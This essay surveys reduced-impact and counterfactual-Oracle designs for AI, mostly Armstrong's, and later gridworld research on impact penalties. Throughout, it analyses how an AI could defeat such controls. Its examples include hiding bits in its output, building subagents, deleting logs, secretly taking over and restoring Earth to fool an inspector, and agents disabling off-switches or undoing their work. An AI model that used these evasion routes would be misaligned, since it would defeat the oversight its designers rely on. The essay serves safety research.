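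A commenter objected that Alice must assign some probability to people getting the y-coordinate elsewhere. This matters little if the probability is small. For instance, if random digits replace Bob's answer, a correct x-coordinate raises the chance of a hit by only about one in a million. The ideal inspector is a bigger problem, because a correct x-coordinate would be a one-in-a-million event without Alice. Any surviving record of it would therefore be strong evidence that Alice was on. The scheme is better suited to coarse-graining, with a list of features that includes the Earth's survival but not the laser's direction.

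Most tasks are harder to divide than a pair of coordinates, but another commenter found a way to split even a yes-or-no question. The designers choose an unrelated yes-or-no problem that AIs can solve and people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob gives the answer to this problem, and Alice says whether it matches the answer to the real question. People can combine the two outputs to get the real answer, but Alice and Bob each assume that the other's output is a coin toss, in which case combining them would reveal nothing.

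One flaw in the asteroid example is that Alice doesn't have to erase its traces. It counts only worlds where the asteroid hits and wipes out most of the evidence of whatever else it has done. A commenter imagined an AI that pays for more computers with a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The AI recruits only people who won't want their money back before the impact. If it assumes the asteroid will strike, it will judge the scheme to be low impact. But the laser destroys the asteroid, so the fraud goes on.

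The method also depends on Alice and Bob not seeing each other. Armstrong and Levinstein consider two mobile robots, each of which must assume the other is off while watching it move. Each robot would have to invent a complicated explanation for what it saw, and the designers could no longer predict its behaviour.

Even if Alice can't see Bob, it can build a robot that can. In *High impact from low impact, continued* (2015), Armstrong calls this a critical flaw. The robot could supply the right coordinate if Bob is off and do something else, possibly catastrophic, if Bob is on. Alice's goal places no limit on what the robot does if Bob is on. Armstrong and Levinstein give the extreme example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. They would like to exclude such artificial rules but have no easy way to tell them from natural ones.

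The robot must be safe if Bob is off. Alice can't predict every situation the robot will meet, so a robot that behaves the same way when Bob is on is probably safe in general. To encourage this consistency, Armstrong proposes adding a third part to Alice's goal, which requires that a hypothetical superintelligence studying Alice's output be unable to work out that it mattered whether Bob was on or off. This helps if Alice builds a robot that ignores Bob. But Alice could also meet the requirement by hiding the instruction well enough, so the repair depends on the same kind of imagined inspector as the original penalty.

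Banning such helpers, or subagents, requires defining them. *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) asks whether an employee, a seduced human, or an idea spreading through the population would count. A pile of rocks with water running through it might be art or a slow computer. One alternative is to forbid an AI from having much influence after it stops running. *Tackling the subagent problem: preliminary analysis* (2016) points out that the AI would then want to build powerful subagents that would carefully reverse their earlier influence if anyone destroyed the AI.

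### What can go through the wire

Whether the exemption works also depends on how designers define O, which commenters on the 2013 post discussed. If the channel is too narrow to carry a useful answer, the AI may send a useless one. The comet then destroys the AI and everything around it, leaving no trace of whether the AI was on. If the channel is too wide, the AI can pursue its goal through the message without limit. Armstrong replied that, for the comet, it seemed enough to define O as the output of a particular wire. This is reasonable when people need only a few numbers. One commenter doubted that any safe range existed for "Build me an FAI" (a friendly AI), or perhaps even for a request to explain how to build and aim a lunar laser within twelve months. The answer would be a plan that people would have to carry out.

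Another commenter suggested starting with a single bit of output, so that the AI could only approve or reject a plan. Escaping would change the world by far more than one bit, so the AI would try to stop people from releasing it. But each use gives the AI another bit of influence, and the commenter didn't know how short a dangerous sequence could be.

An apparently harmless answer can also carry extra signals. Suppose the laser will hit the comet even if the last two digits of each coordinate are wrong. The AI then has 10,000 equally good answers to choose from, which gives it about 13 spare bits for other purposes. It could also vary the timing of the pulses on the wire. The commenter who raised this problem wanted O to have only as many bits as the solution needed. Under Armstrong's definition, the timing is exempt if O means everything that happens on the wire, but unusual timing still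 counts as a trace if O means only the twelve digits. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), warned that even a "correct x coordinate" could be dangerous if the AI had to work out the physics for itself, since the number might affect the world in some unintended way. She argued that with a formal model of the laser and asteroid, people could use a safe AI that only solves mathematical problems.

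The AI might also hide a message for a later AI. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem but said it required a dangerous later AI, which would be very bad anyway. His reply doesn't remove the incentive. P would search for such a message outside the channel, but inside it the AI only has to hide the message from people, because R takes O as given.

The coordinates themselves could do harm. A commenter suggested that the AI might shrink the comet and redirect what was left towards a city. Armstrong couldn't see how this would help an AI whose goal was to save all humans. Another commenter replied that some people make lucid arguments that destroying a particular city would make human extinction less likely. Whether the AI spares the city therefore depends on u, but the penalty was meant to make an AI safe even when u is badly specified.

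In one objection, the AI uses the exempt message to help hide everything else it does. It sends coordinates that make the laser break the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth, blocking the view from outside for 49 years. Under the cloud, the AI can do what it likes while calculating how the Earth would have developed without it, then restore the Earth to that state before the inspection. The cloud doesn't count against the AI, because the comparison world received the same coordinates and has the same cloud. Armstrong had suggested making the inspector's data more precise further from Earth, where escaping light would reveal what the AI had done, but the dust would stop much of that light. He called the objection an interesting thought and said he would have to consider it more. The AI would still need to restore the Earth well enough to fool P, but it could use the exempt message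 to make that easier, so the risk isn't limited to what people do with the answer.

One commenter worried about an AI that could observe its own output. It might decide to send an impossible message only if it did not see one, then conclude from the contradiction that its signal had failed and the penalty no longer applied. It might also aim the laser at its own activation wire and restart itself without X. Armstrong answered the first trick by citing his ban on anthropic reasoning. The restart would need a separate safeguard because it is a physical action, not just an inference.

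Armstrong accepted that the AI could use the channel to take over "in the traditional way", and wrote that "the output channel is the only unsafe part of the system". If the rest of the design works, this helps, because people can concentrate on guarding the channel instead of the whole system. The AI no longer has a reason to withhold a good answer, undo its results or silence the people who benefit. But it can still gain by deceiving the people who read the answer, and they are much easier to fool than P.

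### Taking away the reason to manipulate the reader

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to make the message itself safe. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the Oracle and that the Oracle prefers release to anything else.

The counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from people, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. Otherwise, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. A manipulative message earns nothing in either case, because people don't see it after an erasure, and without one the Oracle has already shut down by the time they read it. The Oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

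In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the company's profit was fixed. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that fixed figure plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, publishing a prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. After the network was trained only on erased predictions, its error fell to zero when nobody read its answer, but not when people did. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication could instead predict 10.5, and publishing that prediction would make it come true. The counterfactual Oracle has no incentive to do this, but people who read its answer need to remember that it predicts what would happen if nobody read it.

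People could ask the Oracle where the comet will be when the laser is due to fire, and an automatic system could check the answer whether or not anyone reads it. That system must resist tampering, since it is the Oracle's only source of reward during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke also say that people must not put the same question to a second Oracle after an erasure, because the first might base its prediction on the second one's answer. In the comet case, following that rule could mean losing the planet. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this problem with an Oracle whose answers are erased only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer.

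Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, chooses from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. This limits what it can say, but safe answers may not be safe when combined. If people trust messages of up to five bits and need a ten-bit answer, they might ask two Oracles for half each. If people can't check one half without the other, the Oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and both gain when it leads to their release. Alice and Bob would have no such motive, since each ignores worlds in which the other is running, but this holds only until one of them builds a subagent that takes the other into account.

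## Doing nothing, switching itself off, or acting and erasing the evidence

The simplest way for an AI to leave few traces is to stop running. A commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* considered this for an AI that has to make a thousand paperclips with as little impact as possible. Self-destruction might work, but it would produce no paperclips, and what people learned from it could still change the world a good deal. The commenter thought the AI might instead order some paperclips by mail and then shut down, because people would learn very little from that.

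Armstrong's November 2013 design includes a shutdown of this kind. After an hour, the designers wipe the AI's mind and shake the room. They would have to do the same after a failed activation signal, because otherwise the wipe would reveal that the AI had been on. If the wiping and shaking happen in both worlds, they add nothing to R.

An AI that blew itself up would do much worse. Suppose the room has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding during that hour if the AI is off. Making an explosion certain then gives an R of about a million, compared with 1 for sitting still until the wipe. The penalty therefore discourages dramatic self-destruction. But it gives the AI a reason to delete any of its logs that might survive the wipe, which are the records investigators would most want to read if something went wrong.

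### Why switching off may not be neutral

Another reader of the 2012 post wondered why an oracle would use massive resources to restore the course of history, when using them is itself a huge change, instead of just turning itself off. The reader saw little harm in such a machine anyway, because people would seem to fail, as if by magic, to build oracles of this kind and would go on to build a friendly AI instead.

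Wedrifid answered that any of the oracle's options, including turning itself off, could change the world massively. If the oracle shuts down, its builders will move on to another plan, probably a prototype with different restrictions, and the first oracle can't control what that prototype does. Wedrifid expected switching off to have larger consequences than most answers about Turing machines.

This is a good objection to an AI that tries to minimise every consequence of its choice, but it is much weaker if the AI compares its silence with an accidental one. As with the halting question, people who receive a blank will react the same way whether the AI or a random event produced it.

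Suppose that after an accidental blank the builders rerun the same AI 80% of the time and design a new one 20% of the time. If they can't distinguish a deliberate blank from an accidental one, these probabilities are the same on both sides and R is 1, even if the new AI later transforms the world. But suppose they find a log showing that the AI chose to say nothing, and this makes them 95% likely to design a new one. Then

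R = 0.95²/0.2 + 0.05²/0.8 ≈ 4.5.

This answer to wedrifid therefore fails if any record of the AI's reasoning survives. It works most directly when the random event blanks a finished output. If the random event stops the activation signal instead, the answer works only if people outside cannot tell a machine that ran silently from one that never started, which the closed room is supposed to ensure.

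In the 2012 post, Armstrong also suggested a way to limit how much people learn from a single run. Designers might commit to running a million different reduced-impact experiments, which could conceivably make each one less socially significant. One silent machine in a million would hardly change anybody's plans, but this doesn't help with the first few experiments if people react before the rest are run.

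### When people try again

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein distinguish two ways people may respond to a failed start. They may question their probability estimates, which the two-gate arrangement described earlier addresses, or they may switch the AI on again. For the second problem, the footnote suggests adapting Armstrong's barriers to acausal trade, which is bargaining between agents that never communicate and only reason about what the other would do. The adapted barriers are meant to stop the AI from taking later activation attempts into account, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't work out the details.

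A retry does little to change the penalty for silence, because the engineers may try again whether the AI stays silent or the signal fails. But it can greatly reduce the penalty for acting. If the engineers are 90% likely to try again, and the second AI would take over the world just as the first would, the probability of a takeover by the inspection date is 0.9 in the never-activated world. The first AI can then take over with an R of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the engineers can hold the chance of a retry to 1%, R rises to 100.

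In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong also described a way to get the benefits of self-destruction without destroying the AI. The disciple works in a hidden box surrounded by chaotic processes. A random process, Y, has a very small chance of annihilating everything in the box after an hour, and the designers make the master AI indifferent to Y. The master then judges the disciple to have little impact, whatever happens later, as long as the disciple stays in the box for that hour. Armstrong called this a poor solution that might show the problem was not completely unsolvable.

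One commenter asked what anybody would have to show for it once "all the matrioshka-incinerators have finished their little dance". The disciple and its paperclips usually survive, because Y almost never happens. But if the master plans as though the box will be destroyed, it has no reason to limit what the disciple does after the hour is up. The scheme with Alice and Bob has a similar gap.

### Forty-nine years of freedom and one of repairs

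A reader of the November 2013 post suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and still pass the inspection. It would spend the last year resetting the region around the Earth to the state it had calculated the region would be in if the signal had failed.

Armstrong doubted that the AI could hide so much from an inspector more intelligent than itself. It would have to move materials back to where they would have been, reconstruct 49 years of art and engineering, and create new people and societies with false memories of a long past. It would also have to replace the light that had already left Earth with images of people who had never existed.

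The AI cannot recapture the light that has escaped if it waits until the repairs begin. By then, light from the first day would be 49 light-years away, and nothing can overtake it. Armstrong imagined mirrors all around the solar system to catch the light, but asked how the AI would hide them and account for the material they were made from. The mirrors would also have to be in place before the light reached them, so the AI would need to build them unnoticed before it did anything conspicuous, as well as making the repairs afterward.

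Armstrong suggested giving the inspector more precise data further from the Earth, which would make the plan harder still, but the reader replied that a steep difference in precision could leave too much room for changes nearby. With such a difference, data that could misplace a star across the galaxy by a metre could misplace a person on Earth by much more. The reader conceded that it would be very difficult to hide 49 years of different history, but still thought the AI had an incentive to extend its privacy, for example with the cloud of comet dust described in the previous section.

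Restoring the world makes sense for the AI only if u rewards something that the repairs leave intact, or something that happened before them, such as each paperclip on the day it was made. If u instead counts the paperclips that exist in year fifty, the repairs would destroy everything the AI had gained. Designers could remove much of the motive by making u depend only on the state of the world at the inspection. This would be hard for a task like saving lives, which is valuable well before year fifty.

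Another commenter expected the AI to spend 49 years becoming as capable as possible, one year defeating the inspector, and then eternity pursuing u. On this view, a longer delay only gives the AI more time to plot. The longer inspection, from year fifty to year sixty, would partly address this. The reader who first proposed a second inspection would have liked to extend it forever, but predictions become too uncertain for that, so they suggested demanding a close match at first and letting the ratio approach 1 as time passes.

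The same reader suggested starting the inspection an hour after activation, which would leave the AI no long period of freedom. Armstrong replied that the fifty-year delay gives traces of the box's contents time to disappear. An ideal inspector who arrived after an hour would probably find many traces in the room, so even an idle AI would have a large R.

### Penalising the worst moment

The any-moment penalty that Armstrong proposed in 2012 deals directly with late repairs. If R(t) is the deviation at time t, then

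R = max R(t),

where the maximum runs over every moment the designers choose to cover. Armstrong intended this rule for a list of features, which can leave out the inside of the room and so avoid the problem of an early inspection.

Suppose u is 1 for a takeover and 0 for doing nothing, and μ is 1.

| Plan | Largest R at any moment | R in year fifty | Score if only year fifty counts | Score under the any-moment rule |
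|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Take over openly, then restore the world | 1,000 | 1.01 | −0.01 | −999 |
| Take over in secret from the first day | 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The rule makes the 49-year plan a terrible choice, however good the repairs are, but it leaves the score of the secret takeover unchanged.

A reader of the antimatter-bomb design described a small case of such hiding. An AI that wants to make a paperclip without anybody finding out might disable or subvert the sensors around its box. It might also do nothing until a few seconds before the explosion and then quickly make a single paperclip, so that almost no information about it escaped. The reader considered this a fairly innocuous failure, and I agree, because the bomb destroys the AI seconds later.

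A commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* raised a different problem with the any-moment rule. Using an AI for anything will make the world look very different in 100 million years, so the largest deviation will be enormous whatever the AI does now. The commenter suggested giving later deviations less weight, with a factor such as e^−t.

Discounting has a drawback, though. Suppose the weight falls by about 1% a year. An open takeover with an R of 1,000 would then count as only about 0.9 if the AI waited 700 years. A patient AI could leave a dormant machine somewhere and rely on the discount instead of hiding what it did. Limiting the rule to deviations that the AI can predict is probably a better answer to the commenter, since most differences so far ahead are unpredictable.

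### What the weight μ can and cannot do

Whether the AI does nothing, does useful work or conceals its activity depends on μ. Suppose the paperclip AI's modest plan of ordering clips by mail gets most of the available u but leaves slight evidence that the AI was on.

| Plan | u | R |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Order some paperclips by mail | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Take over the world openly | 1 | 1,000 |

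Modest work beats doing nothing if 0.9 − 1.05μ is greater than −μ, that is, if μ is below 18. It beats the open takeover if 0.9 − 1.05μ is greater than 1 − 1,000μ, that is, if μ is above about 0.0001. Designers therefore have a very wide range of values to aim for. If they started at 100 and kept halving μ, the AI would do nothing at 100, 50 and 25, and would order the paperclips at 12.5.

A concealed takeover would also have a u of 1. If the AI can hide the takeover well enough to bring R down to 1.01, the takeover beats modest work at every μ because it has a higher u and a lower R. The AI would then never order paperclips by mail. As designers lower μ, it does nothing until μ reaches 100 and then takes over in secret.

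If the AI can get R no lower than 1.2, modest work is the best plan for any μ between about 0.67 and 18. This range depends on how well the AI can hide.

| R of the concealed takeover | Values of μ for which modest work is best |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | none |
| 1.06 | 10 to 18 |
| 1.2 | about 0.67 to 18 |
| 2 | about 0.11 to 18 |
| 1,000 | about 0.0001 to 18 |

The range disappears once R for the concealed takeover falls below about 1.056. In general, as designers lower μ, the AI first takes the action with the highest ratio of u to R − 1. For mail-order paperclips, this ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18. For the concealed takeover, it is 1/0.01, or 100, if R is 1.01, but only 5 if R is 1.2.

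This is a concrete example of Armstrong's warning that an AI might jump from idleness to danger. In the second row of the table, designers who started with a μ of 76 and kept halving it would next try 38, 19 and 9.5. The AI would do nothing at 19 and take over in secret at 9.5, so the designers would never see the useful behaviour in between. They could take smaller steps, but they don't know how small the steps need to be, and in the first row no step is small enough.

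Armstrong and Levinstein think turning μ down could fail mainly because people may talk about whatever the AI does. Every action may then have large effects that the AI can predict, and there may be no safe μ. In the example, if gossip about mail-order paperclips raised R as much as a takeover did, the AI would choose the takeover whenever it acted. But if gossip raised R to only 40 and every takeover had an R of 1,000, values of μ from about 0.0001 to 0.023 would still be safe. There is a safe range only if R keeps rising with larger effects and the AI can't hide them.

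Lowering μ step by step also gives the AI a reason to wait. A commenter on the November 2013 post compared this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The AI refuses to act so that its successor will get a lower μ, and this continues until the penalty hardly matters.

Suppose μ is 5. Ordering paperclips then scores 0.9 − 5.25 = −4.35, while doing nothing scores −5. But suppose doing nothing leads the designers to lower μ until a later version takes over and makes every clip it can. If u counts those clips too, doing nothing has a u of 1. Its R stays at 1, because the designers would also have lowered μ after a failed signal. Doing nothing then scores 1 − 5 = −4, which is better than ordering paperclips. Armstrong thought barriers to acausal trade could prevent this, as with retries. A simpler precaution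 would be to count only the clips the present AI makes, though designers would have to define which clips those are.

### How much one event leaves behind

In the example, the outcome depends on whether a powerful AI could bring R for a takeover below about 1.056. Philosophers not thinking about AI have argued about the related question of how hard it would be to remove every trace of an event.

David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, wanted to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not. He considered a world in which President Nixon never presses the nuclear button, and asked what would have happened if he had. One possibility is that the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets, so there is no war. This would take only a small "miracle", a local violation of the laws of nature. But the two worlds would still differ. In the one where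 Nixon presses the button, his fingerprints are on it, his gin bottle is emptier, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying the image of his finger is travelling into space.

Making the world exactly as it would have been would require removing all of these traces. Lewis argued that this would take a huge and varied miracle, because erasing a pulse of current, rearranging the magnetised grains on a tape and changing a memory are different kinds of process. The traces also spread quickly, so removing them would take more and more separate changes.

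Lewis thought this was because later events overdetermine earlier ones. An event leaves many separate sets of traces, and each set, together with the laws of nature, may be enough to establish that it happened. A forger could fake one trace, but the world would also contain traces of whether anyone had the means to fake it. Lewis presented this as a plausible fact about worlds like ours, not a necessary truth, since it wouldn't hold in a world that contained only a single atom.

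Lewis's argument explains why, as wedrifid remarked in 2012, it is "harder to fix things than it is to break them." Lewis assumed laws under which two worlds are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. Under such laws, an AI can never, without a miracle, make its world identical to the one where the signal failed. It can only make the remaining differences too faint for the inspector to detect in noisy data.

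The likelihood ratio makes this much harder when there are many traces. Suppose an AI leaves ten independent yes-or-no traces, each of which would have had a 50% chance of appearing without it. To keep R below 1.056, it has to bring the probability of each trace to within about 3.7 percentage points of 50%. With a million such traces, the margin is about 0.012 percentage points. If the traces aren't independent, the task may be easier, because one intervention might correct many of them at once. But the variety of traces in Nixon's case suggests that no single intervention would correct them all.

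The AI also has to be almost certain that its cover-up will succeed. Suppose the cover-up either works perfectly or leaves one unmistakable relic that would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing without the AI. A one-in-a-million risk of leaving the relic adds (10⁻⁶)²/10⁻¹² = 1 to R, raising it to about 2. To stay below 1.056, the AI would have to keep that risk below about one in four million, whereas doing nothing involves no such risk.

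### The egg that nobody cracked

Lewis admitted that he didn't know how to connect his asymmetry with entropy, the measure of disorder that tends to increase with time. Elga made the connection in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001) and concluded that traces establish much less about the past than Lewis had thought.

His example is an egg that Gretta cracks into a hot pan at 8:00. By 8:05 the egg has cooked, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has it on videotape. Running the laws of physics backwards from then would uncook the egg and return it to its shell. The reversal requires extraordinary coordination, because vibrations in the pan and waves in the air must converge at exactly the right moment to throw the egg upwards.

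Elga then moves a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and runs the laws backwards again. The altered molecules disturb their neighbours, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never converge. Going backwards from 8:05, the egg stays in the pan, cools and eventually rots. In the usual direction of time, a puddle of rotten slime in the pan gradually became fresher until, at 8:05, it looked exactly like an egg Gretta had just cooked. Her memory and the neighbour's tape are false, and they formed through equally bizarre processes.

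So a tiny change can separate a world where all the traces are accurate from one where they are all misleading, and the fundamental laws allow both. Elga thinks the same holds for many ordinary processes, such as milk mixing into coffee or a balloon popping, as long as the parts interact strongly enough for the disturbance to spread.

This defeats the claim that traces and laws together guarantee what happened, but it does very little to help an AI hide what it did. The inspector in Armstrong's design compares probabilities and doesn't need a guarantee. A cooked egg in a pan is overwhelming evidence that somebody cracked it, because rotten slime almost never turns back into a cooked egg. An AI also couldn't use the backwards process to erase evidence. To return a cooked egg to its shell, it would have to control the motions of an immense number of molecules, and by Elga's argument a mistake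 about a few of them could ruin the result. Throwing the egg away and buying another would be easier, but the purchase would leave new evidence, such as a receipt.

A later paper, *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011), defends Lewis's approach. It proposes that judgements of how similar two worlds are should also take account of the laws of the special sciences (those other than fundamental physics), and it includes the second law of thermodynamics among these laws. A world full of un-rotting eggs would then be very unlike ours, even though it breaks the fundamental laws in only one tiny place. This dispute is about what makes counterfactual statements true. Both sides accept that false traces of Elga's kind would have to form in ways that nobody ever sees.

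### Where the laws do the erasing

In some possible worlds, an AI wouldn't have to erase anything. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step. A board with one live cell and an empty board are therefore identical one step later, and no inspector could tell which one came before. Lewis assumed laws that rule this out, because under them different worlds never become the same.

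For our world, Armstrong relied instead on chaos, which scrambles information without destroying it. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* assumes that the AI can't solve the equations accurately enough to work back from a scattered cloud to the paperclip once inside it. Something small in a sealed box can disappear this way without any effort by the AI, but the dismantling of a planet can't, because the light from it travels outwards through nearly empty space, where there is little to scramble it.

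An AI could also avoid having to erase evidence by steering events towards outcomes that were likely anyway. Suppose it can decide an election that each candidate would otherwise have had a 50% chance of winning. The result it chooses has a probability of 1 with the AI and 0.5 without it, so R is only 2, and the AI doesn't have to create false memories or catch any light. If it needs to control ten independent events like this, R rises to 1,024, about the same as for the open takeover in the example.

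## Later comparison worlds and the tests run on them

An AI gains by erasing its traces only if R still counts what it did earlier. Victoria Krakovna, Alexander Turner and others who worked on impact penalties from 2018 onwards treated this incentive as a fault in the baseline, which designers could fix by choosing a different comparison. Armstrong's critics had relied on thought experiments, but these later researchers tested their penalties on simple learning agents, and some of the agents did undo their own work.

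### From the never-activated world to the inaction baseline

Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, recalled that very little published work built on Armstrong's proposal in its first five years, and his own survey of the early literature covered only four papers. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) then set the direction. Both studied agents that learn from rewards in gridworlds, small simulated worlds of squares where the agent moves one square at a time.

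Krakovna and colleagues split an impact penalty into a baseline and a measure of how far the world has deviated from it, so designers could choose each separately. The agent's score still has the form u − μR, but the penalty applies at every step instead of once in year fifty.

They mention Armstrong and Levinstein's never-activated world as one way to define a baseline of inaction. Their own "inaction baseline" is the world as it would be if the agent had taken the null action at every step so far. In a gridworld the two are the same, because the null action is defined to have the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. This simplification removes the unreliable wire, the engineers who might try again, and anyone who could notice that a machine is running but idle.

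### The vase on the conveyor belt

In one of their gridworlds, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The designers want the agent to do this and then stay put. With the inaction baseline, the agent often takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt, where it breaks.

It does this because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps losing reward for as long as the vase is intact. Suppose a run lasts 20 steps, the agent rescues the vase on the second, and the penalty μR is 2 on every step when the world differs from the baseline. An agent that then leaves the vase alone loses 2 on each of the 18 remaining steps and finishes with 50 − 36, or 14. If the agent puts the vase back and the vase breaks four steps after the rescue, the agent loses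 only 8 and finishes with 42.

Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The incentive is the same as in Yudkowsky's cancer example, but on a small grid with one object. Here too the agent keeps its reward, because u rewards it for rescuing the vase, not for the vase being intact.

### Comparing each action with doing nothing now

Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares an action with the null action, given everything it has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent is no longer penalized for the vase being intact. It would be penalized for putting the vase back.

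If each action that changes the vase's fate costs 2, once, the example comes out like this:

| Plan | Score with the inaction baseline | Score with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it | 14 | 48 |
| Rescue the vase and put it back | 42 | 46 |

The choice of baseline affects whether an AI gains by hiding what it did. In Armstrong's design, deleting a log of last week's activity can lower the penalty R, because the log is a trace of the AI. With the stepwise baseline, the log is part of the world as it stands, so deleting it is a change that may be penalized. Likewise, if people have already learned what the AI did and changed their plans, the AI has no reason to push them back to what they would have done without it. I find this the most convincing reply to the charge that impact penalties reward covering up.

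The simplest stepwise comparison looks only one step ahead, so it misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent drops it from a tall building. Researchers therefore add "inaction rollouts". The agent predicts what will happen if it acts now and then does nothing, and compares this with what will happen if it does nothing from now on.

People's reactions are delayed effects too, so if the AI considers curing cancer openly, a rollout counts the resulting publicity at the moment of choice. The AI has no reason to suppress the news later, but it still has a reason to choose a secret cure in the first place.

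Offsetting can also return if the AI chooses a whole plan at once. Naiff and Goel point out that penalizing a plan over a period amounts to using an inaction baseline that starts when the plan does, so the AI may again gain by undoing its effects within that period. They don't think this is always bad, since a robot that opens the door to fetch groceries should close it again. They worry more about reversing changes made long ago, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

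### Harm already set in motion

Krakovna herself, posting as Vika (2020), described a drawback of the stepwise baseline in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. In her example, an agent drives along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision and the agent receives the penalty for it in advance. From then on, the agent will hit the pedestrian if it does nothing, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking counts as a deviation. Preventing the death doesn't remove the earlier penalty.

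The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because the pedestrian survives in the world where the agent never moved. The same incentive to offset its own effects makes an agent return the vase to the belt and stop at the light, so a baseline that removes all offsetting removes that incentive in both cases.

Doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where the null action leads to a crash at almost any moment. Since the crash would spill the coffee anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that neither baseline always represents a safe way to behave.

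In the post she wrote as Vika, Krakovna preferred to keep the inaction baseline and change the task reward. If the agent earns its reward for each step on which the vase is intact, it loses reward by breaking the vase. In the example, the reward of 50 spread over 18 steps is about 2.8 per step, which is more than the penalty of 2, so the agent leaves the vase alone. Where designers can't write such a reward, she suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward.

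The remedy works only for effects that the task reward covers. Rewarding an AI for every day a patient stays alive would protect the patient, but the AI would still gain by keeping the cure secret unless designers also rewarded it for making the cure public.

Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes another weakness. An AI can build a second AI and from then on take only the null action. Each later comparison is between the null action and itself, so in a predictable world the penalty falls to zero whatever the second AI does. This defeats every measure of deviation, including Armstrong's own long list of features. The list still works with the inaction baseline, because the comparison world contains no second AI.

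Commenters replied that rollouts would penalize the AI, when it built the second AI, for whatever the second AI was going to do. One of them added that this in effect turns the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. If so, the incentive to erase traces returns. A second AI that erased its traces would leave fewer lasting effects for the rollout to count, so building it would incur a smaller penalty than building one that did not.

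### Two ways of measuring deviation

The tests also depend on how an agent measures its distance from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which is based on how easily the agent could still bring about each possible state of its world. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, and breaking a hundred makes many more unreachable.

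Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue, and the agent works out how well it could achieve each one after an action (Q) and after the null action (Q₀). Then

R = Σ |Q − Q₀| / Σ Q₀,

where both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. The goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 randomly generated ones, and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their gridworlds.

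The vertical bars make the penalty count gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose a robot will be shut down if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory, it stays able to pursue all its goals, so a penalty that counts only losses ignores the hiding. Turner and colleagues gave this as a reason to count gains too.

### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues compared the starting state, the inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline. They trained each agent for 10,000 runs, tuned μ separately for each penalty and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. On their scale, 1 is the behaviour the designers want and 0 is the behaviour they want to avoid.

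The sushi gridworld tests whether an agent interferes with other people. A dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents whose penalty measured relative reachability or attainable utility against the starting state scored 0, because they took the sushi away to stop the customer from eating it. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty.

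In the vase gridworld, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The inaction baseline did much worse. Of the eight penalty versions tested with it, five produced offsetting, two avoided it, and one avoided it some of the time. With the stepwise baseline, all eight performed well.

The two exceptions penalized only irreversible losses. The agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt incurred no penalty to offset. But each version failed another test. With one, the agent disabled its off-switch in another gridworld. The other didn't distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones, and the agent pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. None of the eight versions with the inaction baseline passed all four tests.

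Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. In two, the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person, and every agent with a penalty succeeded. The other three tested whether an agent returned a rescued vase to the belt, blocked a pallet on its way to a person, or disabled an off-switch that would otherwise end the run.

| Agent | Puts the vase back | Blocks the pallet | Disables the off-switch |
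|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | yes |
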